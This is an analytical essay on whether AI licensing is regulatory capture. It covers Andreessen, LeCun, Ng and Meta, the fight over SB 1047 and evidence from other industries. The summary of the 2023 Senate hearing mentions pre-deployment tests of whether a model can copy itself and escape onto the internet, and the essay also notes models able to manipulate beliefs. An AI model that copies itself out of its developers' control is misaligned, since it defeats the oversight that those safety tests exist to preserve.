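# The argument that AI licensing is regulatory capture, as made by Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz

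## What is AI licensing, and who calls it regulatory capture?

AI licensing is a legal requirement that developers get government permission before training or releasing an AI model. In 2023 several people in the AI industry proposed it for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. Others in the industry objected that licensing would mainly protect the market leaders and would end the free release of models. The best known of these critics are Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI and invests in it; Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, the owner of Facebook; Meta itself; and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), along with its co-founder Marc Andreessen. They call the danger regulatory capture, meaning regulation that comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

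Licensing differs from other kinds of regulation mainly in its timing. Under a disclosure duty, a developer must report information such as test results or accidents, but may still release the model. Liability applies after harm, when a court makes the developer pay. Under a licence, the developer can't release the model until the government approves. A pre-deployment veto is a public body's power to delay or block a release. Any licence to deploy includes one, but a government can also hold a veto without licensing anybody. For example, a law could let developers release a model unless an agency objects within, say, thirty days.

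An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers it learns in training, also called parameters) anyone can download, run and modify. Most people in this dispute loosely call such models "open source". Releasing the weights is very hard to undo. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers on application in February 2023, and that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. If a government withdraws the licence for a hosted chatbot, the company can switch it off, but nobody can recall files from thousands of private machines. For open weights, the decision before release is therefore nearly the only one a regulator can make.

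### The proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government might require licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing records a plan with three parts. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale, and could revoke the licence. A model would have to pass safety tests before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would then audit the results.

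Altman said the licences were for models on the way to artificial general intelligence, and that nobody needed a licensing agency for what models could do in 2023. The easiest trigger would be a compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used in training, but he preferred a capability threshold. This would cover, for example, a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would work under a lighter framework. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI and Google, although open-source developers would "still need" to "comply with things".

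Some of the critics' later arguments already appear in that transcript. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman said he expected only a few companies to build the most capable models and saw some benefit in having fewer to watch. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favoured licensing, warned of regulatory capture through rules so heavy that only big companies can meet them. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, the position Ng took six months later. Since IBM is itself a large company, the large firms were not all on one side.

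*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and some means of enforcement. Licensing is the strictest means they discuss. A licence to deploy a model would work much like drug approval. They thought developers might also need a licence to build the model, because someone could steal it or the company could use it internally before release. They called licensing "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and thought that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

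Anderljung and colleagues raise the capture objection themselves. A licensing regime, they wrote, "could have the effect of centralizing power with the companies licensed". They attribute capture itself to the regulator's need for expertise. Private companies employ many of the people who understand the most advanced models, so the advice the regulator gets leans the industry's way. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers, waiting periods before former regulators may work for the firms they oversaw, and powers to stop abuses of market dominance, but they don't estimate how well these measures would work. Both camps accept that the danger is real, but they disagree about whether safeguards can contain it and whether AI is risky enough to justify taking the chance.

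### The case against licensing, in its holders' words

Andreessen wrote the fullest version of the argument in June 2023, in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on a16z's website. He based it on an economists' story about the prohibition of alcohol. Baptists wanted the ban because they believed drink was ruining the country, and bootleggers wanted it because they would get rich selling liquor illegally. In AI, the Baptists are the people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are chief executives who stand to make money from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", a line Fortune (2023) quoted that September. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers win, and that the Baptists serve as their cover even when the Baptists are right.

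Andreessen's evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. He argued that the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. This evidence is thin, because the banks did not necessarily grow because of the law, and Andreessen doesn't compare their growth with what would have happened without it. He was more specific about the mechanism in a podcast that July. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) quotes him saying that a firm would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" to be in the AI business at all. A large company can spread that cost over far more sales than a start-up can. Andreessen added that the lobbying was also aimed at open source, and called a ban on publishing code an attack on free speech. When Confino asked which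 big companies he meant, an a16z spokesperson declined to give examples.

Most of the essay is about the risks of AI rather than regulatory capture. Of five feared harms, Andreessen rejects four, namely that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things. He answers that making a bioweapon or robbing a bank is already a crime, that legislators can ban new bad uses as people identify them, and that governments should use AI for defence. Supporters of licensing would reply that prosecution comes too late when the harm is very large and the offender does not care about prison. Andreessen saw this problem, which is why he relied on defensive uses of AI, but neither side could establish in 2023 how far the technology could solve it.

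He had held the general view for years. Andreessen (2014), in *How 'Regulatory Capture' Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers*, called Utah's attempt to ban the start-up Zenefits a classic example of capture. This suggests that he is sincere, but it also means that he had formed the argument before he applied it to AI.

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published that October, is the more famous text, but it contains no argument about licences. It is a creed, and a great many of its sentences begin "We believe". It calls AI a "universal problem solver" under the heading "Intelligence", and mentions regulatory capture once, in a list of enemies, between corruption and monopolies. Fortune (2023), covering the manifesto on the day it appeared, read that line as its only mention of regulation. Andreessen also wrote that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could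 have prevented are "a form of murder". By that reasoning, a licence that holds up a model for six months would lead to deaths too.

In a post on X that autumn, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Tangermann quotes the post directly in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, but a paraphrase in the news site The Decoder names Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, instead of Amodei. LeCun was addressing Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three eminent researchers who had warned about AI in public, and he told them that their fear-mongering gave the lobbyists ammunition. As in Andreessen's version of the argument, the scientists are the Baptists and the executives are the bootleggers.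 LeCun's worst case was a handful of American and Chinese companies controlling the AI platforms through which people get their knowledge and culture.

Sutskever's comments from inside OpenAI give his suspicion some support. Explaining earlier in 2023 why the company kept its work closed, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", words that Fortune reprinted in September. But he was talking about trade secrets, and a firm can guard its secrets for profit while wanting regulation for other reasons. The libertarian magazine Reason made a more careful argument about Altman: his call for rules may well have been altruistic, but a government-sheltered market could still give OpenAI a first-mover advantage. This argument doesn't depend on knowing Altman's motives, which is useful because his position changed. He proposed a licensing agency in 2023, but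 by May 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, he was asking senators for regulation that "does not slow us down".

In *Keep Open Source Free!*, a November letter to his readers, Ng (2023) distinguished the technology, such as a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on), from its applications, such as a medical device that uses the model with patients. He wanted good rules for applications and none that would slow down the technology. He wrote that some companies "that would rather not compete with open-source", along with some nonprofits and individuals, were exaggerating the risks, and that this gave legislators cover. He also described a motive unrelated to regulatory capture: some people in the United States wanted to keep open models away from the country's adversaries. Ng thought this would sacrifice too much progress.

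He objected to more than licensing. The rule he named was a set of reporting requirements for foundation models in the European Union's AI Act, and the letter does not mention licences. An argument that licensing shuts out small firms does not automatically apply to reporting requirements.

### Four premises

Without the rhetoric, the case rests on four claims, and the three men lean on them differently.

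| Premise | Andreessen | LeCun | Ng |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks are overstated | Central; he grants only misuse | Central; he calls doomsday scenarios "preposterous" | Yes; he grants some concrete harms |
| Rules should govern uses, not the technology | Yes; existing criminal law covers most bad uses | Yes; he accepts regulation of products | Central |
| Permission favours large firms | Central | Central | Secondary; he stresses the motive of firms that dislike open competition |
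| Permission is incompatible with open weights | Secondary; he says lobbyists want to block open source | Central | Central |

The case against licensing depends most on the claim that the risks are overstated. Anyone who accepts that claim needs little else to oppose licensing, because even a light burden is too much if it brings no benefit. But someone who rejects it can agree that requiring permission favours large firms, as Anderljung and colleagues more or less did, and still want licences for the most dangerous models. The capture claim alone shows that licensing has a drawback, but not whether the benefits outweigh it.

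The distinction between uses and technology works well for Ng's medical device, where a regulator can deal with the manufacturer, but less well for a criminal who downloads a model and runs it at home. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono raised the related difficulty that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud.

The 2023 texts mostly assert, rather than show, that licensing conflicts with open weights. A government could in principle license an open release, so much depends on the conditions it sets. Some early proposals did lean towards restricting open releases, as the critics feared. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to be able to withdraw a model at short notice, "for example by not open-sourcing models until doing so appears sufficiently safe". They also quote Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, who wanted the government to be able to say that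 tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

### What the holders stood to gain

All of them had an interest in the outcome. Andreessen ended his June essay by promising that he and his firm would back as many AI engineers as they could. He was an early investor in Facebook and, as of July 2023, sat on Meta's board, as Confino reported. LeCun worked for Meta when he wrote his post, and announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company. The Decoder suggested that Meta hoped to make its open Llama models a kind of operating system for AI applications, as Google did with Android on phones, and to earn money from services built on them. In its view, LeCun could have worked anywhere, was stating his own beliefs, and may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. Ng runs an investment firm, AI Fund, and a teaching company, DeepLearning.AI.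 His November letter ends with an advertisement for a course made with one of AI Fund's companies, a connection he disclosed.

Meta is itself a large, established company, so the dispute is not simply between small firms and large ones. Altman's proposal to treat small open-source projects more lightly would have done little for Meta. The Decoder expected the next Llama to match GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model, so a threshold set to cover OpenAI's future models could soon have covered Meta's too. Meta and a16z later made the argument as institutions in their 2024 letters against California's SB 1047.

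Andreessen wrote that it is not enough to "impugn their motives" and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. A little further on, he wrote that AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers". If being paid to hold a view counted against it, a16z's investments would count against a16z's view too. A fairer rule is that a financial stake makes a statement weaker evidence, because the speaker would probably have made it whether or not it was true, but that doesn't make it false. Whether a licence costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs Google depends on the licence, not on who raises the question.

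A speaker's stake in the debate matters most when we have only the speaker's word for a claim. Examples are Andreessen's claims about big companies he doesn't name, LeCun's reading of what three rival executives wanted, and Ng's report that few senior American officials take the risk of extinction seriously. The stake matters much less when anyone can check the claim against the text of a bill or the public record of who lobbied for it.

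## Were the objections to California's SB 1047 accurate?

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill was detailed enough to check the critics' claims against. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May, as Fortune (2024) reported, and both houses passed an amended version in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Because the text kept changing, an objection that was accurate in June could be out of date by September.

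### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power. The bill was meant to prevent very large harms, such as weapons that cause mass casualties, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage.

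Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause one of these harms, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill prohibited any release that carried an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026, and the state's Attorney General could sue for penalties or ask a court to stop a violation.

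The bill never required developers to get the government's permission. Developers would judge the risk themselves, and the state could challenge their judgment in court. Wiener (2024) said so on 1 July, in a reply to a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator. In a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren on 11 August, Wiener (2024) called licensing "overly invasive" and noted that Sam Altman had recommended it.

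An earlier version of the bill came closer to requiring a licence. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 1047* (2024), their analysis for a hearing on 18 June, that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime". Yet under the committee's own amendments, starting in 2028, developers could not have released a covered model without a certificate from a private auditor. A new state agency would have accredited the auditors, though the certificate itself would not have been government permission. The final text has only the yearly audit.

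Several provisions that the critics attacked also changed between June and the final vote.

| Provision | June 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of a covered model | Creates a new covered model at 3×10^25 operations, whatever the cost | Same line, but only if the cost exceeds $10 million |
| Compliance statement | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no perjury clause |
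| Shutdown duty | "A covered model", plus derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a new board |

### Why opponents called it capture anyway

Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, called the bill "blatant regulatory capture" in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview the firm published on 19 June (Midha, 2024). His argument doesn't depend on the bill requiring a licence. He repeated Andreessen's point about the cost of lawyers, and added that large companies' lobbyists would shape the bill's unclear definitions while start-ups, academics and open-source researchers had no say.

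Y Combinator organised a letter the same month, warning that the bill could "undermine competition", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). Over 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Rob Sherman of Meta also wrote against the bill in June. Ng again called for rules on applications instead in his newsletters.

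On 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent the most detailed letter, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. He too expected legal costs to handicap start-ups "to the benefit of big tech".

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or share open software and models, wrote on 8 August that they supported regulation in principle. They praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster and did not allege regulatory capture, but they wanted large changes to protect open-source developers.

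### Start-ups and the $100 million threshold

In his July letter, Wiener wrote that the bill would reach "only large labs, not startups". Andreessen Horowitz answered that even early-stage AI startups routinely have training costs above $100 million, and that several of its own companies had raised well over that sum to train their models.

Neither statement quite fits the bill's text. The bill had no exemption for start-ups. Its threshold depended on what a developer spent on one model, not the company's size or age. A two-year-old firm that spent $150 million on computing for a single model would have had to comply, but a firm that raised $150 million and spent it on salaries, data and several smaller models would not. The letter's evidence is about money raised, so it shows that some start-ups could afford to train a covered model, but not that they routinely did.

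Midha asked whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries, data, human feedback and earlier training runs. The bill's text at the time already answered most of this, since it counted only the cost of computing power at average cloud prices. His question about earlier runs was fair, because the definition doesn't specify whether failed attempts count.

Midha also predicted that most start-ups would move away. The reason Y Combinator gave in its letter was that companies outside California would escape the bill. Wiener replied that it would apply to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text contained no such condition, and neither did the final version. But a law with no geographical limit gives a start-up less reason to move. The firm also argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its border, which would make moving worthwhile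 again. It therefore warned in the same letter both that the bill applied too widely and that companies could easily escape it.

### The forecast that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups

Andreessen Horowitz predicted in its letter that the number of models covered by the bill would "at least triple within the year". It counted at least three existing models trained with more than 3×10^25 operations (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4), up from none sixteen months earlier, and said the computing power used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year.

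The count uses the wrong threshold, 3×10^25, which applied only to further training of a model that was already covered. These three models were trained from scratch, so their threshold was 10^26, and Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had reached it. The correct starting number was therefore zero, so it could not triple.

The growth rate supports part of the forecast. A developer that used 3×10^25 operations in one year and 4.1 times as many in the next would pass 10^26, so the leading companies were bound to reach that threshold soon. But the forecast was about start-ups, and the three models in the letter came from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

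For start-ups the cost condition matters more. The letter appealed to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and compared the bill to export controls of the 1990s, which used a speed limit that any smartphone now exceeds. Unlike those controls, SB 1047 had a price condition, so a training run of a given size could drop out of the bill as computing got cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and fall outside the bill. A developer would need about 2×10^26 operations to be covered again. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw this effect and, unlike the letter, worried that dangerous models might become too cheap to regulate unless the legislature lowered the figure.

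Midha's version of the forecast has a further flaw, because a model that needs less computing is less likely to cross a computing threshold. He argued that better algorithms would soon let developers match a 10^26 model with far less computing, and that the threshold would therefore cover many more models. His point about algorithms shows that the threshold would become a poor measure of danger, which is a good but different objection to the bill.

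Counting the models above 10^26 operations in later years would not settle the matter either, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million. More start-ups would have come under the bill only as more of them spent that much on computing for one model. Some well-funded start-ups would have done so, but the ordinary start-up in Y Combinator's letter, building a product for healthcare or finance, was not close to spending that much.

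### Modified models

Start-ups more often adapt somebody else's model than train their own, so the rules on modified models mattered more to them. They usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost, and that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

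The first half was correct. Under the June text, fine-tuning that used 3×10^25 operations created a new covered model, no matter how little it cost. The lack of a minimum cost made little difference at 2024 prices, because if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 cost about $30 million. But from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have changed the computing threshold, and without a minimum cost, it could have lowered the threshold far enough to cover small firms. The letter was wrong to say that the Division's power had no guardrails, because any change had to reflect the scientific literature and international standards, and to target the models that posed the greatest risk.

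The second half was false. The bill placed its duties on the "developer", meaning whoever trained the model or fine-tuned it above the threshold. Someone who made a smaller change created a "covered model derivative" but did not become a developer, and the company that had trained the original model remained responsible.

The August amendments closed the real gap. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, who was counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained that nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have any obligations, and that no agency could change that figure. The final text confirms this. The drafters also put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative, so that, read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than that was not a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, and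 if anything it helped the companies.

### Perjury

Y Combinator warned in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this a scare tactic. The risk of jail came from perjury, which requires a statement the speaker knows to be false. Developers would not have committed a crime by making an honest mistake about a model, or because the model later caused harm.

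He was right about that, and Andreessen Horowitz did not repeat the claim in its August letter. The firm conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" and made a narrower argument. The bill at the time required a senior officer to certify the size of the harms a model might cause and the risk that the company's precautions would fail. These are matters of judgment, and an officer who could be prosecuted over them will ask a lawyer, who will advise listing every conceivable danger, so the state would learn very little from the certificate. This is a reasonable criticism of the June wording, although it applied only to companies with a covered model.

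The letter overstated the requirement by suggesting that developers would have to swear to these risks before their products went on sale. Both the June text and the final one set the deadline thirty days after the first release. The final text also dropped the perjury clause, though Calvin noted that the existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still apply.

### The shutdown duty

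Critics called the shutdown capability a "kill switch" and argued that nobody could release an open-weight model that had one. In July Wiener replied that recent amendments had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown requirement ended once a model left the developer's possession.

The June text was not crystal clear. It defined a full shutdown as stopping "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". As Andreessen Horowitz observed, "controlled by a developer" limits only the derivatives. But the text also counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so the shutdown duty did not extend to a copy that a stranger had downloaded and the developer did not control. The drafting fault therefore had little practical effect, and the final version fixed it by adding "controlled by a developer" to the covered model too.

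The letter's other argument was that every model would need a kill switch, because a developer can't know before training whether a model will be covered. But a company about to spend $100 million on computing probably would know. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also noted that a developer could build the kill switch into the hardware that runs the model rather than into the model itself.

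Companies running open-weight models on a very large scale in rented computing clusters did have reason to worry. The bill required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down the machines of any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, and the final text included machines that only ran models. These companies could have lost the use of those machines, though not their copies of the weights.

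### Protection for open-weight developers

Wiener listed several protections for open source, including an advisory council and a seat on the board that oversaw the Frontier Model Division. Andreessen Horowitz replied that none of these protected anybody. It argued that advice was not an exemption, and that a court might use the council's guidelines as evidence that a developer had acted unreasonably. The firm had the stronger argument on this point. The final text kept the board seat but dropped the council, and the new $10 million threshold protected people who modify open models rather than those who release them.

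The bill posed a more serious problem for developers who release open models, because it would have made them responsible for what other people did to those models. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody will type a ransom note. The comparison is a little unfair, because the bill dealt with catastrophes, not ordinary crime. But staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also had doubts. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), whereas about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning are enough to start changing how a model behaves. The original developer would have had to answer for every modification that used up to nearly a third of the original computing power, and the staff wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

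Midha claimed that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for the harms in the bill. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's critical article on a16z's campaign, showed that this was untrue. The bill required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as something short of certainty. The August amendments lowered the standard to "reasonable care", the usual test in negligence cases, and limited the bill to harms that a developer's model had caused or "materially enabled".

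Even so, the final text prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative of it would materially enable a catastrophe. This rule would have restricted open releases more than closed ones, because a company can't cut off somebody who abuses published weights. The difference would have been small for models without such dangerous capabilities, but the rule might have barred a company from publishing the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon. To that extent, the charge that the bill favoured closed models is accurate.

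### Who opposed the final bill, and what followed

Opposition continued after the August changes. OpenAI (2024) wrote against the bill on 21 August and said it supported federal regulation. Its chief executive had proposed a licensing agency to the US Senate fifteen months earlier. Google and Meta also disapproved of the bill, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Anthropic was the exception among the large developers, having contributed to the amendments. On 12 September, the venture capital industry's association, NVCA (2024), asked Newsom to veto the bill.

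This line-up is evidence against the idea that the largest companies wanted the bill to protect them from competitors. It doesn't refute the argument about compliance costs, because a rule that burdens every company can still burden small ones more.

Newsom did not base his veto on regulatory capture either. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, an unofficial summary, he objected that the bill regulated models by size rather than by the risk of their use, so it would miss small models in dangerous settings and over-regulate large ones in harmless settings. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill would cover too many small developers, whereas Newsom worried partly that it would cover too few. His objection that the bill overlooked how models are used is close to Ng's.

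After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state but, like SB 1047, does not require a licence. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. This revenue test addresses the objection about start-ups more directly than SB 1047 did, because it depends on the company's size rather than the cost of one model.

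## Does licensing protect the largest AI companies from competition?

A licensing requirement could protect the leading AI companies from newcomers in several ways, and the evidence differs for each. Compliance may cost a small firm more relative to its size. Regulators may depend on the leading firms for expertise and write rules that suit them. Officials with discretion may approve the companies they like and delay the others.

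### Fixed costs and exemptions

Suppose a licence costs $5 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork, whoever applies for it. The figure is only an illustration.

| Training budget | Burden with no exemption | Burden if developers below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0 |
| $100 million | 5% | 0 |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $2 billion | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Licensing burdens small firms far more heavily than large ones unless the law exempts them. An exemption shifts the heaviest burden to firms just above the exemption threshold, which matter for competition because they are closest to challenging the leaders. Legislators can lighten the burden on these firms by raising the threshold, but more models then go uninspected.

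Supporters of licensing reply that training costs already keep most companies out. This is a good answer to concerns about the cost of paperwork, since a firm that can raise $100 million for training can probably raise another $5 million for a licence. It is a weaker answer to concerns about delay. If a start-up spends $10 million a month and has nothing to sell yet, waiting two months for approval costs it $20 million, four times the price of the licence. A company with older models on the market earns money while it waits.

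An exemption for small firms also needs a measure that keeps separating them from large ones. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that compute thresholds suited regulators because huge training runs need scarce chips and energy, so the rules applied only to big companies that could bear them. But developers were starting to improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. If more firms can reach the frontier with less training, a regulator must either miss some dangerous models or lower the threshold and burden smaller firms. In a May letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that favours regulation, suggested choosing which developers to review instead of which models. That would spare small firms, but someone would have to decide which developers to include.

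### Research on other industries

The Chicago economist George Stigler set out the classic version of capture theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that an industry with enough political power will use the state to keep newcomers out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since it was created in 1938. Stigler also compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned many trucks and in states where railways carried freight too far for trucks to compete. So the railways, the established industry, did not always win. Stigler's theory predicts that the politically strongest group gets the rules it wants, and in AI that group might want no rules.

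The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, provides evidence from the technology industry. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the entry of new apps.

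GDPR isn't a licence, and it applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including an app maker with one employee. A law confined to frontier models would not apply to such a firm, so the app study is weak evidence about licensing with a high threshold. The websites' behaviour is more relevant, because they may have kept the big suppliers on the grounds that these seemed safer under an untested law. A hospital might choose an approved AI model over an unapproved one for the same reason.

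In an early June 2026 letter in his newsletter The Batch, Ng compared AI licensing with the licensing of hair braiders. Many American states require hundreds of hours of training before anyone may braid hair for money, although the risks are lice and occasional infections. According to Erickson's *Barriers to Braiding* (2016), Mississippi, which required no training, had over 1,200 registered braiders in 2012, while neighbouring Louisiana, which required 500 hours, had 32 licensed ones. Some of the gap may be due to people braiding without a licence, and Erickson's publisher, the Institute for Justice, campaigns against these laws. In *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?*, Blair and Chung (2019) compared workers on either side of state borders across many occupations and estimated that licensing reduces the number of people in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

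Requiring permission does keep people out. But 500 hours of training is a large part of what it takes to become a hair braider, whereas $5 million is a small part of the cost of a frontier model. The case for a licence also depends on how dangerous the activity is, which is why few people object to licensing surgeons. Ng partly accepts this. He chose braiding because its risks are tiny, and in the same letter he called the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model a "legitimate risk".

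The closest evidence on regulators' dependence on industry expertise comes from a set of interviews. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how capture might happen in the United States. Fifteen described the industry setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 influence over academics and 9 the management of information. They mainly feared no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Seventeen opinions can't show how often capture occurs, but they undermine the assumption that a captured regulator will be strict, because a company that employs most of the people with the relevant expertise can use them to weaken a rule as well as to tighten it.

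### Opposition without a stake in the market

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, called the lobbying for licences regulatory capture in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They also argued that malicious developers would ignore the law, and that catching them would require increasingly intrusive surveillance of data centres as training got cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, would cost less than $1 million to train, though the cloud prices they list put the figure between about $0.8 million and $2.3 million. In their view, concentration is also a safety problem, because when thousands of apps depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all.

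These arguments conflict a little. If training gets cheap too fast for anyone to police it, a licence can't keep competitors out for long either. Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing would cause a delay of a few years at most. But a few years is a long time in this market, and a law that honest firms obey and others ignore could reduce competition without reducing the danger much.

### What the large companies have asked for

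If licensing protects the leading companies, we would expect them to lobby for it. OpenAI did so in 2023 and then stopped. In May 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz asked about a government process of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". Two months earlier, in its proposals for the White House's AI action plan, OpenAI had asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws. It also asked for restrictions on Chinese models, which would have protected it from some competitors without licensing.

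Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, partly returned to their earlier position on 30 November 2026. The Next Web reported that they proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that passing each limit should require proof of adequate safeguards. Such limits would restrict the leading companies first and give the others time to catch up. But an agreement among competitors on how good their products may be resembles Andreessen's "cartel" more than licensing does. OpenAI also suggested a yardstick from its own chief scientist.

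Anthropic is the clearest example of a large developer that supports a pre-deployment veto. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a transparent process set by statute. It published the statement on the day the government forced the company's newest models offline, which makes a purely selfish motive less likely, but a company in that position would also prefer clear rules to arbitrary ones.

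Much of the political money has gone toward opposing regulation. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. The following month, Meta announced its own committee for state elections and promised tens of millions of dollars. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. This contradicts Andreessen's bootlegger story, because his firm and OpenAI's president funded the same campaign. It looks more like what the experts in the interview study feared.

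### The American release controls of 2026

Donald Trump's administration initially agreed with the critics. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, David Sacks, then its chief AI adviser, had spoken of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. By early May the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to show the government their models early.

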